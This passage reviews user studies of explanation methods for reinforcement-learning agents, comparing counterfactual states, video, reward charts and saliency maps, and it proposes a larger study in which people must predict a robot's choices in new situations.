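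Participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The counterfactual states made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but one that hunts blue ghosts can score higher.

That reason is less persuasive for the similar test in the RACCER study. One agent walked around walls to keep costs low, while the other chopped through them to save time, and participants had to say which agent they would use for each goal. They were right 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL, when guessing would give 50%. The RACCER group had been better at predicting single actions, so people can learn to predict many of an agent's moves without noticing the difference in priorities that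 should decide whether to use it.

Amitai and colleagues tested how well people could judge agents' preferences from COViz, which pairs videos of what followed from the agent's action and from its second-best one. In their first study, 115 people each saw either a summary of the agent's behaviour, COViz, the agent's values split by kind of reward, or COViz and the split values together. Because each person saw only one of these, differences between people made the results noisier, and participants couldn't say which kind of explanation they preferred. A second study avoided these problems by having 49 people try several explanations each, but what they learned from one may have helped them with the next. Amitai and colleagues report that combining COViz with the split values significantly improved people's performance, which suggests that seeing an outcome and knowing how the agent values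 it are complementary.

Huber and colleagues compare scores across studies for three kinds of explanation. They give 37% of the maximum score for saliency maps, 50% for their own counterfactual states (although their average of 1.65 out of 3 would be 55%) and 60% for split values. These figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so the order could easily change in a direct comparison.

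Towers and colleagues directly compared four explanation methods, none of them counterfactual. They trained each Ms Pacman agent to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. One hundred people tried to identify the agent's goal from each kind of explanation, answering four questions per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants also rated each method from 1 to 5.

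| Explanation | Goal identified | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

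The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance. Saliency maps misled people, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The video did best, and it relies on a record kept during training, so the result gives some practical support for keeping such records. That support is limited because the study had no group that only watched the finished agent play, which might have revealed the goal just as well.

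### Whether people know that they understand

In Towers and colleagues' study, people rated their understanding of the agent's goal about the same with the sentence (3.50) as with the video (3.56), but they were right nearly twice as often with the video. They rated the chart of rewards lowest, but their answers with it were the second most accurate. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. Confident answers based on the video were more often correct.

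The same gap between opinion and performance appears in studies of counterfactual states. All 60 participants in Olson and colleagues' study called the explanations they saw useful, including the group that became no better at finding the faulty agent. In Huber and colleagues' study, the GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was not more satisfied than the control group. A one-sided test for higher satisfaction gave a p-value of 0.996, which means that satisfaction was lower than in the control group. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.01. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the frames.

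Ratings and performance sometimes go together, but the results are too mixed for a high rating to replace a test of understanding. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, the group given experiential explanations had the highest average ratings on everything except trust. It rated understandability at 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for Q-values and 3.00 for heatmaps. Across the whole study, 89% of the people who found an explanation useful got both predictions right. Singh and colleagues' explanation group was more accurate and more satisfied, and reported less mental effort. Users rated RACCER as more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

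Trust is even harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues' explanations increased trust, which they count as a success, but the participants had just watched agents go wrong in all four cases. More trust would be appropriate if participants had learned when the agents would work, but the questionnaire could not establish whether they had. Having participants choose between agents, as Huber and colleagues did, is a better test because it shows whether people rely on the right agent for the job.

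In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise the field for relying on ratings. They argue that ratings can depend on how researchers word a question and whom they ask, and that researchers often declare an explanation successful without testing it on its intended purpose or audience. They recommend combining ratings, which can show what people prefer, with measures of what people can do. Most of the studies above tested explanations on members of the public recruited online, so they provide little evidence of whether developers could use the same explanations to debug an agent.

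### A neural network in place of a reader

User studies are slow and expensive, so Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) used a small neural network in place of a human reader in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. They were explaining a reward function, rather than a policy, learned from demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building in a grid world. Each explanation showed two short sequences of actions from the same starting point, one real and one counterfactual, with the average reward for each.

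Wehner and colleagues trained the network on 800 such pairs to predict both the individual rewards and the difference within each pair, so that it would learn by contrast, as people often do. The network then predicted the rewards for new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, where 1 would be perfect. It learned most from pairs selected by a thorough search, less from those selected by a quicker method, and much less from random ones.

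The test shows that the explanations contain usable information about the reward function, and it offers an easy way to discard poor ones before a user study. As Wehner and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that people could extract that information. The network received 46 hand-made features for each sequence and could use them all at once, whereas a person can follow only a few. Giving more weight to short sequences, which should be easier for people, made little difference to the network's predictions or made them worse. The network also received 800 explanations, while Huber and colleagues' participants saw five per agent.

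### A study that could settle the matter

To find out which explanations help most, researchers would have to test several methods on one agent, with one set of questions that have right answers. Suppose the agent is the robot at the junction, after training on many layouts, and that every explanation has already passed the checks of faithfulness. Researchers assign people at random to groups that see one of the following:

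- only the robot's past choices
- a video of the robot in similar situations
- an explanation that the method produced for some other decision
- a sentence in which the researchers state the true reason
- an explanation of this decision from one of the methods, such as a counterfactual state, values split by reward, influence predictors, a reverse world model or simulated futures

The mismatched explanation would show how much of the benefit comes from just having something to read. The researchers' sentence would show how well people can do when they know the reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) includes similar reference points, with explanations by people as an upper bound and templates as a lower bound.

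The questions should concern new situations, because otherwise an explanation may contain the answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that this is especially a problem for counterfactual explanations. Someone who has seen that the robot would go up if there were a gate across the stairs can simply repeat that answer when asked what it would do with a gate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) deals with this by explaining a failed task on one map and asking for predictions on another.

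For the robot, researchers could leave the stairs where they are and make the lower route two moves longer. Going down would then be worth 0.0625, while going up would still be worth 0.125, so the robot would go up despite the risk. People who know only that it avoids stairs would probably predict that it goes down. In another question, researchers could move the stairs to the lower route. Someone who has learned that the robot prefers "down" would get this wrong, while someone who knows about the risk of falling should get it right. Participants would state their confidence in each answer and rate the explanation only at the end.

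Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Alabdulkarim and colleagues had 21 people in each group. If the true success rates were 86% and 67%, as in their experiential and Q-value groups, researchers would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single comparison.
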